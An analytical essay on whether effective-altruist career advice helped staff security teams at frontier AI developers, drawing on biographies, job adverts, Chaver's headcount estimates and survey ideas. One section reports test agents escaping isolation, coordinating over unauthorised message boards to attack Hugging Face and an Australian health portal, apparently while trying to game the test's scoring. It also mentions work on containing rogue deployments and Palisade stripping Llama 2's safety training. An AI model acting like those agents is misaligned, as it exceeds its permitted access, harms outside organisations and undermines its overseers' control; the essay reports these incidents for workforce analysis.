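Neither biography mentions the AI safety community. Nor do those of Gudanets, Knight, Stuckey, Bolina and Bruce A., which makes seven people in all. This looks like strong evidence that such ties are rare, but a simple calculation shows how little seven biographies can rule out:

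| Share of security staff with a community tie | Chance of seeing no tie in seven biographies, if everyone mentions theirs | The same, if only half mention theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 70% |
| 25% | 13% | 39% |
| 50% | 1% | 13% |

The table treats the seven as a random sample, which they aren't, because leaders and conference speakers are much more likely to have public biographies than the engineers who install updates or answer alarms. If developers recruited leaders from big companies and junior staff from the community, these biographies wouldn't show the junior hires. If the community had supplied half of all security staff, and those people were open about it, there would probably be more signs of it by now. The evidence is quite consistent with a share of one in ten.

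There is no known census of these teams. Developers could answer much of the question by anonymously surveying staff about their previous work and what first interested them in the job. The survey would need to include former staff, or it would miss early employees such as Ladish.

### What the job adverts show

Job adverts cover roles whose holders have no public biography, but they describe the person an employer hopes to find, who may differ from the person it hires. When Gudanets joined, Anthropic was advertising for people to handle incident response, cloud security architecture, and the security of containers and virtual machines. Cloud companies already employ such specialists, so an experienced candidate could move to Anthropic without changing profession.

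The guide for applicants to Anthropic's security teams gives a similar picture, if it is genuine. Anthropic apparently tests engineers on coding and on designing a large, secure system, then asks them to present a technical project. After two days of further interviews, it checks their references. None of the listed stages is specifically about catastrophic risk, although interviewers could raise it in any of them. The guide says the steps may change.

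Anthropic isn't relying on effective altruists to fill its security jobs, but it still seems to welcome them. It has advertised on the movement's own website and says it is interested in candidates who care about AI safety. It also matches employees' donations of company shares one for one, up to a quarter of their share grant, a benefit that would particularly appeal to effective altruists.

OpenAI's job advert *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* lists "enabling researchers" and "preparing for future transformative technologies" among the security team's principles. The second phrase would be familiar to readers of the EA Forum, but it would also suit a company that expects its products to become much more powerful.

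AI developers sometimes need to investigate their own employees. In October 2026, the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An investigator in such a case has to decide whether an employee's searches are suspicious or just part of the job. People learn to do that in places like the FBI or a large company's investigations team.

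xAI wanted somebody with even more specific experience. Duke Capital Partners' *Sr. Security Engineer*, a copy of the advert on an investor's job board, asks for at least eight years in security compliance or related work. The successful candidate would assess the risks of new models and products, deal with outside auditors and regulators, and explain to colleagues why the rules exist. Someone who entered compliance as soon as they read the 2019 call wouldn't have eight years' experience until June 2027.

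### Engineers who were already there

Developers can put more people on security without hiring. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers left model training to help with security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

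Anthropic gave three reasons. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its employees were using so many autonomous AI agents that older ways of controlling access no longer worked well. It was also adding computers faster than a security team of fixed size could protect them. Each team had to meet strict conditions before going back to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

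The 150 engineers are twice as many as the 75 jobs that Zabel and Muehlhauser had thought plausible for the whole field by 2029. But those jobs were for people with significant security expertise, while these engineers were on loan and also worked on reliability and privacy. If a third of them worked only on security for three months each, that would add up to about twelve and a half years of work. That is a lot for one company in one spring, but it is equivalent to a fairly small permanent team.

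Some of the work suited people who knew Anthropic's systems better than they knew security. For example, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone had approved it. A security engineer can write that rule in an afternoon, but every program that legitimately sends data out will stop working unless somebody adds an exception for it. The engineer who built the program is the person most likely to know about it. Knowledge of the systems is also needed to remove access that accounts don't need, retire old systems, and make internal services check each other's identity before they communicate.

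This supports the conference mentor's case against retraining IT engineers as specialists. But Anthropic still needed people to choose the priorities and decide when each team had finished, and its security team directed the work.

The effort also had a large gap. Anthropic admitted that it had missed the environments where it and other organisations tested its models. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests, after an outside organisation mistakenly left an internet connection open. Anthropic said its internal security hadn't contributed to those incidents. That may well be true, but it also means 150 extra people had been working on a different part of the problem.

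OpenAI did something similar a few months later. In August, Sottiaux moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' unnamed sources, cited by The Indian Express. This can't be compared with Anthropic's 150 without knowing how many production engineers OpenAI employed.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said staff had been warning its leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone who could see the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, thought competition was too fierce for AI leaders to give up speed for security. Anthropic's pause on new features shows that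 a leading developer can make that trade for at least a few months.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, would join its own teams for its next internal "security sprint". They would use OpenAI's AI models to look for weaknesses in its systems.

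## Which security skills are still scarce in AI?

Lending product engineers to the security team, as Anthropic did in spring 2026, helps with work that any good engineer can pick up, but other work needs people who have already done something very similar. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, tried to work out where such people were most needed. The views were her own, not the funder's official position.

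Chaver probably published her findings in late 2025 or January 2026. She called her employer Coefficient Giving, a name it adopted in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026), and sent readers to its call for AI governance projects, which had a deadline of 25 January 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *Request for Proposals*). Her figures therefore predate both Anthropic's effort and the incidents of July 2026, when AI agents being tested got into other organisations' systems.

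### Five problems and about 120 people

Chaver listed the kinds of security work most relevant to catastrophic risk and estimated how many people were doing each. She left out anything that depends heavily on machine learning research, such as training a model to have good goals. She thought five problems were both important and short of people:

- **Confidentiality and integrity:** stopping people from stealing a model or secretly altering it.
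- **Authorisation:** controlling who can use a powerful model, including one that somebody has stolen or released openly.
- **Compute verification:** checking what the owners of large clusters of chips are using them for.
- **Untrusted AI labour:** getting useful work from AI systems that may be working against their owners.
- **Rogue deployments:** preventing, detecting and stopping copies of a model that run without oversight.

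She counted the people by listing organisations and estimating how many contributors each had on relevant projects. The table splits her first problem in two, and an asterisk marks a name based on her examples of the work.

| Area | Example of the work | Estimated contributors | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and algorithms | Making SL5 practical | 30–40 | Yes |
| Tampering with models* | Filtering training data and recording its origin | 30–50 | Yes |
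| Authorisation* | Identity checks, safeguards built into chips | 2–10 | Yes |
| Compute verification* | Checking training runs in data centres | 20–30 | Yes |
| Untrusted AI labour* | Narrow permissions for AI agents | 5–15 | Yes |
| Rogue deployments* | Watching a lab's network boundary | 1–5 | Yes |
| Red-teaming of AI* | Attacking models to find weaknesses | 200 | No |
| Tests of models' hacking abilities* | Benchmarks, decoy computers | 70–80 | No |
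| Tracking attacks by AI* | A system for reporting incidents | 5–10 | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Rewriting old code in a safer language | 150–200 | No |
| Code written by AI | Mathematical proofs, automated testing | 120–150 | No |
| Trust in information | Watermarks, proof of where evidence came from | 150–200 | No |

The priority rows add up to between 88 and 150 people, with a midpoint of 119, which fits Chaver's total of about 120. One of her lists of priorities mentions theft but not tampering. She evidently included the tampering row in her total, though, because the midpoint would be only 79 without it.

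She estimated the full-time equivalent at 40 to 60 people, so the average contributor spent between a third and half of their working time on these problems. The other six areas had roughly 700 to 840 contributors in total.

Chaver called her investigation "relatively shallow" and said she had probably missed independent and non-public research. The amount of non-public research she missed is likely to be large at AI labs, which keep much of their security work secret. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the SL5 Task Force, which she co-leads, as a cross-industry group of around 40 people trying to make SL5 an option for US labs within three years. That group alone could account for everyone Chaver counted as working on theft, which would leave out the employees who protect weights every day at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chaver's total of 120 is therefore better read as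 an estimate of how many people are developing new protections than of how many are guarding models. The total could also be too high if Chaver double-counted people who worked on two problems.

The number of people in each row also depends on how Chaver defined it. She found only 2 to 10 people working on authorisation, whereas *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that more than 100 full-time equivalents work on filters and monitors that block misuse while a model is running. Most of those safeguards protect a developer's own service, so someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without them. Chaver was interested in protections that would still work after a theft, such as a chip that would run a dangerous model only if a safety filter were running too. Both estimates could be right, but "preventing misuse" as a whole is not a tiny field.

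### Security engineers with the right experience

The first group Chaver found scarce was mid-career security engineers who had worked at frontier labs, in national security, or at hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. She didn't explain why they are hard to find, but the reasons probably differ by employer.

Very few companies run clusters as large as a frontier lab's, so few engineers have had to secure one. Those companies need these engineers too and can afford to keep them. Frontier labs have only had sizeable security teams for a few years, so they can't yet have trained many mid-career security staff.

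People from national security know how states attack. According to a speaker in *The AI Security Landscape*, people from the intelligence community said China directly employs more than 100,000 attackers. That number isn't directly comparable to Chaver's 40 to 60 defenders, because China's hackers spy on the whole world and her figure leaves out most ordinary lab staff. But it helps explain why she wanted people who had seen such an opponent at work. Some of them gained their skills on classified projects, so they may be unable to describe their best work in an interview.

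*Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a follow-up to Chaver's investigation, lists the experience wanted for each problem. For preventing theft, the first item is experience building SL5 environments. Hardly anyone can have done this for a frontier model, since RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible. The nearest candidates have built sealed government systems, where developers may accept waiting weeks to bring in one piece of software. An AI lab's researchers won't accept that delay, so the lab needs someone who knows which of the government's rules stop attackers and which it can relax. A person who has only followed the rules may not know this.

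### Engineers who know how AI systems run

The second group Chaver identified as scarce was people with deep experience in AI infrastructure and hardware. A study described by Brachfeld (2026) in *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* shows why ordinary security experience may not be enough.

When thousands of people use a model at once, software called an inference engine groups their requests and shares memory between them to save time. Researchers led by Yunze Zhao at the University of Maryland suspected that this sharing could cause security flaws. Conventional tools usually test one request at a time, so the team built a tool that sends many overlapping ones. It found 16 vulnerabilities in two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, whose developers confirmed 10 of them. Some flaws exposed one user's private prompt in another user's session. Others made the engine freeze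 or silently corrupt its answers, and a user could easily mistake those errors for the model making things up.

A security engineer who didn't know how inference engines group requests would have little reason to look for these flaws. An AI engineer would know about the grouping but might think of it only as a way to save money. Someone who understands both fields can earn a lot by making AI systems faster, so security teams have to compete with the rest of the lab for them.

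Zhao was a second-year doctoral student, so this kind of expertise doesn't always take ten years to acquire. The study supports 80,000 Hours' advice that newcomers should quickly learn one narrow subject. However, Zhao had an experienced supervisor, and finding a flaw is a smaller job than designing a secure cluster.

Hardware security is harder to learn at home. To verify a treaty on AI training, inspectors might attach sensors to a data centre's power supply and network cables. Chips training a large model together exchange a lot of data, so the traffic might reveal what they are doing. But the government that owns the building could try to disguise the traffic, tamper with the sensors or move the work to chips it never declared. The designer of such a system needs to know what AI training looks like at the level of chips and cables, how to make a device that resists tampering, and how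 an intelligence service would try to defeat it. Few jobs teach all of this, because companies don't normally have to prove to a hostile government what their computers are doing.

### People who can write standards

Chaver also found a shortage of people who could persuade governments and companies to adopt protections, including by writing technical standards. She expected progress to start with a policy research organisation defining a problem and suggesting solutions. Engineers would then turn one of those solutions into something usable, and companies would adopt it because of sales, industry standards or regulation.

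Chaver gave two examples of ideas that had moved partway along this route. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to RAND's report on model weights in their safety policies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first to publicly promote a way to check where chips are, she wrote. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. The Nvidia example is better evidence that the last two steps can work, because a company can mention a security level without reaching it.

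A standard is hard to write because an auditor has to be able to check it. "Protect the weights adequately" is too vague to check, while "Let no more than two gigabytes a day leave the cluster" is easy to check but would shut down a popular service. The author needs enough engineering knowledge to choose a workable limit, the patience to negotiate it with rival companies, and some credibility with security officials. An engineer who can choose the limit may have little interest in negotiating it or winning officials' trust. Chaver thought few technical standards were ready to go into legislation.

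She said other people would be useful too, including founders and formal verification experts. She said academic security researchers could help design very secure systems, but warned that their work wasn't always easy to turn into something companies would adopt.

### How 80,000 Hours' list compares

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours named shortages in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, a list close to Chaver's. It also named a shortage of people who combine long security experience with an understanding of modern machine learning, but gave no headcounts for any of these. Chaver helped with its review, so the agreement between the two lists shouldn't count as a second independent finding.

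Chaver listed standards writers among the scarcest people, while 80,000 Hours described a broader need for advisers who can explain technical limits to the people drafting rules. 80,000 Hours thought this mattered most in verification, where a technical mistake could have serious consequences. It also valued management experience, because one senior person can direct several juniors, and said that organisations funding AI security struggled to hire grantmakers.

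Job adverts offer a rough check on both lists. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has sought a security researcher to attack its sandboxes and its controls on AI agents, study insider threats, and then build fixes. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists the San Francisco salary as $214,000 to $280,000. Anthropic's advert for a senior security engineer starts at $320,000. The two jobs may differ in seniority, but a candidate qualified for both would have a strong financial reason to choose Anthropic.

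### Are the other areas really well supplied?

Chaver thought tests of models' hacking abilities, red-teaming, and critical infrastructure were important but relatively well supplied with money, people and attention. 80,000 Hours still listed red-teaming among the most valuable skills.

They may not disagree much. Chaver's 200 red-teamers mostly seem to attack AI models, and she also said that organisations building new protections needed people who could attack those protections as skilfully as a state could. An expert in jailbreaking chatbots may have no idea how to extract a key from a chip. So there may be very few people who can test the hardware a model runs on, even if plenty can test its behaviour.

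Many people in the wider security industry are good at finding flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) counts 39,597 people publicly credited with discovering software vulnerabilities. If one in 300 of them moved to Chaver's priority problems, the number of people working on those problems would more than double. Some of those credited may have found a single bug years ago, and finding a flaw is different from designing a system without one. But the comparison suggests that the field could grow quickly by persuading a small fraction of existing experts to move, provided employers can identify the suitable ones.

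Chaver's ranking of critical infrastructure is harder to defend on numbers alone, because 150 to 200 people is a tiny workforce for protecting power grids, hospitals and water supplies. Her better argument is that governments and large companies already know these systems matter. She expected the US government and an OpenAI fund to provide more money, but thought hardly anyone outside the AI safety community would work on containing rogue AI.

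The boundary between these areas may also move. ARI (2026), a US policy group, wants the government to treat the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure and support more research on securing it. It argues that some flaws affect many companies' systems, so no company can deal with them alone. If the government agreed, some of Chaver's neglected problems could get the official attention that power grids already receive.

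Chaver's priorities oddly omit tracking attacks by AI, though she found only 5 to 10 people working on it, fewer than on verification or preventing theft. She noted that Google and Anthropic did some tracking but weren't the ideal organisations for it. She didn't rank problems by headcount alone, so she may have considered this one less important. But her figures don't support the claim that all work on AI-enabled hacking has enough people.

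People with different aims produce different rankings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks a public library of AI security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness. It cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for evaluating AI security. Such a library would help thousands of ordinary companies use AI more safely, but it would do much less to stop a state from stealing a frontier model, which was closer to Chaver's concern.

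### Keeping AI systems in

In July 2026, hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used unauthorised message boards to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent also got into the data portal of Australia's public health system, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models the same month.

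A lab that defends itself only against intruders can miss this kind of problem, because an agent starts inside the lab's defences, with accounts and tools the lab has given it. In a hacking test, those tools are for breaking into computers, and the agent scores points for using them well. The lab has to make sure that the agent can reach only the practice targets, and that somebody finds out quickly if it reaches anything else.

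Security engineers have some relevant experience, because malware analysts have long run hostile programs in sealed environments. But those programs don't usually invent a new plan when the first one fails, or recruit hundreds of other programs to help. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take one person more than 190 hours, so a lab needs engineers who can build automatic monitoring and someone with the authority to stop a test when an alarm goes off.

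The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until the 20th, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Catching such agents takes many of the same skills as catching a rogue deployment in Chaver's sense, though these weren't quite one because OpenAI had started them itself. She had found at most five people working on rogue deployments and at most fifteen working on how to use untrusted AI safely.

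*Key problems in AI infrastructure* points out that AI workers, compared with human insiders, are numerous and tireless but have less access to the outside world, and that their developer can modify them directly. It suggests a response plan for escaped agents, modelled on NIST's guidance for ordinary incidents. Such a plan would specify who can shut down a cluster, who calls the victim and who preserves the records. An experienced incident responder could write much of it without knowing any machine learning.

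Anthropic attributed its incidents to the connection that an outside organisation had left open, not to staffing. It mentioned the limits of a fixed-size security team only as a reason for the company-wide effort that had begun in April.

METR's main finding about motive was that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying to work out how the test was scored. That doesn't show whether OpenAI had enough people watching them. The incidents are good evidence that labs need people who know how to contain AI systems, but they don't show how many such people OpenAI or Anthropic already had, because a team of any size can leave a connection open or close it.

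Demand for these people has probably grown since Chaver counted them. In September 2026, Apollo Research advertised on the EA Forum for researchers in security and AI control, and for staff to protect its own systems.

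## How much of the security staffing at AI developers can be credited to the push?

The push could be given some credit for a developer's security staff in three cases: someone says the advice changed their career, someone with ties to the community holds a security job, whatever led them to it, or the team is stronger than it would have been without the push. Only the third is a counterfactual contribution, meaning a difference the push made. It is also the hardest to show, because the employer might have hired someone else just as good.

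| Person | Credits the advice? | Community tie and a security job at a frontier developer? | Would the team have been weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer who read the 2019 post | Yes | Not known to have worked at DeepMind | Unknown |
| Hans, the disappointed consultant | Yes | No, he joined a consulting company | – |
| Jeffrey Ladish | No, he already worked in security | Yes, at Anthropic until 2022 | Probably, for a while |
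| Nova DasSarma | No known account | At Anthropic, but the evidence of a tie is weak | Probably, for a while |
| Jason Clinton | No known account | Yes, at Anthropic from 2023 | Unclear |

Nobody in the table both credits the advice and is known to have worked in security at a frontier developer.

### People who explain their own careers

The Google engineer who credited Zabel and Muehlhauser's post was about to start the six-month security rotation. Another reader later asked how the change had gone and where the engineer had ended up, but apparently got no answer. The engineer may have gone back to ordinary programming after the rotation.

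There are probably more cases than these two, since most people who change career never write about it on a forum. Over 40 later posts and comments on the EA Forum and LessWrong link to Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, though some are duplicates or translations. Jeffrey Ladish said in his February 2024 talk that many more people had been approaching him and 80,000 Hours about security, and that about 100 had come to an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. That is good evidence of interest, but some of those people may already have been security professionals.

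People who care about AI security can also move between developers for other reasons. In *Career update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic because it had become much harder to get papers approved, and he no longer felt able to do the work he thought most important. Carlini does research and doesn't guard a company's systems, but without his explanation, someone counting security people at Anthropic could easily credit his move to the push.

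### Surveys and private records

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working on long-term risks or interested in doing so. Zabel, who had co-written the call for security careers a year earlier, managed the project. According to Eli Rose's write-up, the survey asked about people's life stories and about specific organisations, which is the sort of detail needed to judge the push's influence. But it captured influences from some years better than others, and Open Philanthropy didn't publish all the results, partly to protect respondents' privacy. The survey also took place before Anthropic existed, so even the full results would miss most of the relevant hiring.

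80,000 Hours also surveyed its users in 2022, asking which problems they thought most pressing and how its resources and other effective altruist ones had affected their career plans. Someone who chose AI could be a security engineer, a lawyer or a student, so that answer doesn't identify security staff. 80,000 Hours later cited the 2024 survey of effective altruists as evidence that it was still "a highly influential factor". Surveys like these are likely to exaggerate how many lab staff can be credited to the push, because a security engineer who has never heard of effective altruism has no reason to fill one in.

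The most useful records are probably private. 80,000 Hours tracks plan changes and job placements, but when asked about its cost-effectiveness, it said that much of its data contained personal details or came from analyses it couldn't share. It also restarted its headhunting programme sometime between 2023 and mid-2025, so it should know which candidates it introduced to which employers.

A commenter on the 2019 post set up a smaller survey asking what kept people from going into security to reduce catastrophic risk, and whether money would help. Staff at Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours could see the answers, but the results don't seem to be public.

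### People with ties to the community

Zabel and Muehlhauser thanked Ladish for feedback on their post, so he helped with the push from the start. According to his own biography, he worked for Anthropic through his security consultancy, Gordian.

Clinton's ties were closer than his book club alone suggests. In earlier forum comments, he wrote that he had been reading the forum for a long time and had met another member at a picnic in San Francisco. He also "earned to give", meaning he took a well-paid job to donate part of the income. During the pandemic, he gave an hour-long training session on building a security team to the Infosec in EA Facebook group, presumably the one that opened six months after the 2019 post.

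The push created a group through which Anthropic's future CISO met effective altruists interested in security. He began his book club invitation, *EA Infosec*, by saying that the community had become "acutely aware" of the need for skilled security people. He had evidently heard the push's message by March 2023, a month before he started at Anthropic. But he described a need in every area that effective altruists worked on, and didn't mention taking a job at an AI company.

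His comments also show why someone like him might need a strong motive to leave Google. Clinton put the pay for a very senior engineer at a top technology company at $750,000 to $1.5 million a year. He guessed that a top performer who stayed had a 40–60% chance of being able to donate over $1 million a year in the last ten years of their career. He gave an early effective altruist startup perhaps a 20% chance of surviving five years and being effective. He thought such startups could compete by offering more meaningful work.

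Clinton's concern about the world may therefore have helped Anthropic recruit him. But his calculation was about startups that might well fail and couldn't match Google's pay. Anthropic was well funded and could offer him a CISO's job, so he may have given up much less than the calculation suggests.

### Would the teams have been weaker?

The strongest example of the push making a difference is Anthropic in early 2022, when security depended on a few part-time people. If Ladish had turned down the work, Anthropic could have hired another consultant, but Open Philanthropy had tried several and found that they didn't meet its needs. Even a few months' gap could have mattered, because people who join a company early often choose systems that it keeps using for years.

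That advantage wouldn't have lasted long. By February 2024, according to Ladish, who had left by then, Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people under Clinton and was due to double soon.

The push may deserve little credit for the staffing of a large security team. Suppose a developer employs 100 security people, ten of whom have ties to the community. Five of the ten would have come anyway, and the other five came because of the push. If the developer could have filled four of those last five jobs with equally good people, the push has added one person to a team of 100. In a team of two part-timers, one added person could be half the staff.

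The push might also matter if its recruits do the job differently from other security professionals. One reader of Bloomfield's career review called this crucial to the argument and asked why an organisation couldn't explain its unusual concerns to ordinary professionals. Bloomfield answered with stories about contractors who had missed the point, and said that many security professionals explicitly don't try to defend against states. This is the most direct evidence for the claim, but the stories are about contractors, whereas frontier developers have hired full-time leaders who had already dealt with state attackers.

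Zabel and Muehlhauser also hoped that a security team member who worried about catastrophe might improve a leading AI project more generally, for example by pressing it to take accidents seriously as well as misuse. Outsiders would rarely see this happen, because a colleague's objection in a meeting could delay a dangerous release without leaving a public trace. The lack of known examples is therefore only weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

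### The 2019 forecasts so far

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that jobs focused on catastrophic risk needed about 3 to 15 security experts in 2019. They thought demand would probably pass 25 in ten years and called more than 75 "plausible". Demand has clearly grown since, but whether it has passed 25 or 75 depends on which jobs count.

| What counts | Evidence | More than 25? | More than 75? |
|---|---|---|---|
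| Full-time equivalents on Chaver's priority problems | 40–60 around the end of 2025 | Probably | No |
| Anthropic's security team | A few dozen in February 2024, due to double | Probably | Possibly |
| Security staff at all frontier developers | No public total | Almost certainly | Very likely |

The top row is probably closest to what Zabel and Muehlhauser meant, because they wrote about roles focused on reducing catastrophic risk. But Chaver was counting people who had worked on certain problems, so her figures don't directly measure demand. A lab with two security researchers and three posts it can't fill has demand for five people but only two contributors. Three academics who each spend a third of their time on a problem count as three contributors, though together they do one full-time job and perhaps nobody is hiring. Some of Chaver's contributors may also be policy or machine learning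 researchers without the "significant" security expertise that the forecasts required.

A count of vacancies would instead underestimate demand, because it leaves out the jobs that employers have already filled. A proper measure would include both filled jobs and the vacancies that employers would fill if they found someone suitable, but exclude jobs that don't focus on catastrophic risk.

The forecasts were about demand ten years after June 2019, so as of October 2026 it's also too early to give them a final score. Demand could pass 75 in 2027 and fall below it again by June 2029, for instance if AI tools took over much of the work or several developers merged.

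By 2029, only Zabel and Muehlhauser's forecast of demand above 25 can really turn out wrong. They called their other forecast "plausible", which means it may or may not happen, and it also depended on growth in AI projects and in attacks on them. They gave no exact probability even for the firmer forecast. If demand is above 25 in 2029, they will have been right, but someone who had said 95% would deserve more credit than someone who had said 55%.

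Even if the post's forecast of more jobs was correct, that wouldn't show that the post helped fill them, since demand could have grown just as fast if nobody had read it.

### Other reasons to build a security team

The commercial motive is the most obvious. When 80,000 Hours introduced its interview with DasSarma, it observed that a business that has spent $100 million on a product won't want it stolen, which is true whether or not the business worries about human extinction. High pay explains how such a company gets its staff, and 80,000 Hours itself told security professionals in 2026 that frontier companies "pay a lot".

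Customers add to the pressure. Bloomfield wrote that many organisations have a security function mainly to meet the regulations and standards required to do business. That would explain quite well why Anthropic had compliance staff once it had hundreds of thousands of business customers. It is a weaker explanation for work on stopping attacks by a determined state, because few customers ask to see that work.

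Other events can explain only some of the security hiring, because of when they happened. The public didn't hear about the 2023 break-in at OpenAI until July 2024, when Anthropic already had dozens of security staff. OpenAI's executives had known for over a year, so the break-in may have influenced their own hiring. Government pressure became much stronger later. In 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the US government forced Anthropic to disable a public version of its Mythos model within days of release, citing national security. A developer that expects this kind of attention has good reason to hire more security people, but that doesn't explain the teams that already existed.

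OpenAI built a security team whose known leaders, including Knight and Stuckey, have no documented tie to the community. This suggests that ordinary motives are enough to staff such a team. If the push had been necessary, OpenAI should have had much more trouble recruiting people like them than it apparently did.

Anthropic seems to have hired security staff sooner after its founding than OpenAI did. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and made its first security hire in 2020. Anthropic was founded in 2021, had part-time security staff by early 2022 and had a CISO by April 2023. This may be partly because Anthropic's founders worried about AI, and partly because language models had become more valuable. A lab founded in 2021 had more worth stealing after a year than OpenAI had in 2016.

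Even if worry about catastrophe led Anthropic to spend more on security, the push may not have supplied the staff. Clinton's biography on the training page for SANS's *SEC595* describes him promoting his team's work to uphold Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise like that gives a company a reason to create more security jobs than its customers want. The people who take those jobs may have come from Google or Netflix without ever reading a career guide. The AI safety community may therefore have done more to create demand for security staff than to supply them.

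Ordinary motives probably account for most of the security staff at frontier developers, but they least convincingly explain work on defending against the most capable states. Ladish doubted that commercial incentives would get any company to SL5, and much of the early work on SL5 defences took place outside the developers.

### RAND, Palisade, Irregular and the SL5 Task Force

RAND is decades older than effective altruism, but people from the push were involved in its work on model weights. RAND thanked Clinton and Karnofsky for their help with the 2024 study, and Ladish had discussed the subject with several of the people who wrote it before it came out. He promoted the short interim version to effective altruists and told them that, without such a roadmap, it would be very hard to know what to do. These connections don't show who paid for the study or whether RAND would have done it anyway.

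The study has probably affected staffing at the developers. Chaver describes it as a voluntary industry standard, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to it in their safety policies. A developer that aims for one of RAND's security levels needs people to build and test the defences. If the push made the study even slightly better or earlier, it may have helped create jobs at all three companies, including for people who have never heard of it. However, the developers could have written their own standards without the study, or may have used RAND's levels to describe work they were already planning.

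Palisade Research has the clearest connection to the push, because Ladish started it after helping to build Anthropic's security programme. Palisade is a nonprofit that studies whether AI models can hack and whether people can control them. Its research can give developers reasons to guard their models' weights better, though it doesn't guard any weights itself. For a few hundred dollars, Ladish's group removed the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. Someone who stole a model could presumably do the same, so developers can't rely on safety training to limit the harm from a theft. Palisade says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has highlighted its work, which suggests that developers notice it but doesn't show that any of them hired more security staff as a result.

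Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, looks much more like an ordinary business. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded it, and it works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Securing the AI Frontier* by Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company. Lahav also helped write RAND's study, which links the company to the same small network. But there is no good evidence that career advice or an effective altruist funder led him to start it. Venture capital and three very large customers can explain much of its growth.

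The SL5 Task Force took its name and goal from RAND. Chaver praises it for consulting both national security experts and frontier developers so that its designs are practical to adopt. Its first funder is unconfirmed. Its purpose is close to what Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted, and it works on a level of security that Ladish thought the market wouldn't pay for. If people from the push founded or funded it, it would be one of the stronger reasons to think they made a difference, because a commercial company would have had less reason to do the same work.

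80,000 Hours now recommends all four organisations as employers. That may help them recruit, but it is not evidence that the push created them.

### What data would settle the matter?

An anonymous survey of current and former security staff at several developers would help most. It could borrow the life-story questions from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. It should first ask people how they came to work in security and then how they came to work on AI, since the push may have had some effect on Clinton's move to AI but none on his choice of security. It should mention 80,000 Hours or effective altruism only at the end, because people may give a name more credit when they see it on a list than they would unprompted.

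If 10% of staff credited the push, a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A sample of 200 would reduce it to about four. That would be enough to tell a small influence from a large one, as long as people with strong feelings about effective altruism weren't much more likely than others to reply.

Staff can't reliably say who would have been hired in their place, so the survey would also need to include hiring managers. A manager could report whether there was a second candidate, how much worse that person seemed, and how long the post would otherwise have stayed empty. Developers could also check whether their rejected finalists went to other AI developers or left the field.

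Without waiting for the developers, 80,000 Hours could publish how many of the plan changes it tracked were into security, how many placements were at frontier developers, and how many of those people already worked in security when it first spoke to them. It could report small counts as "fewer than five" to protect people's identities.
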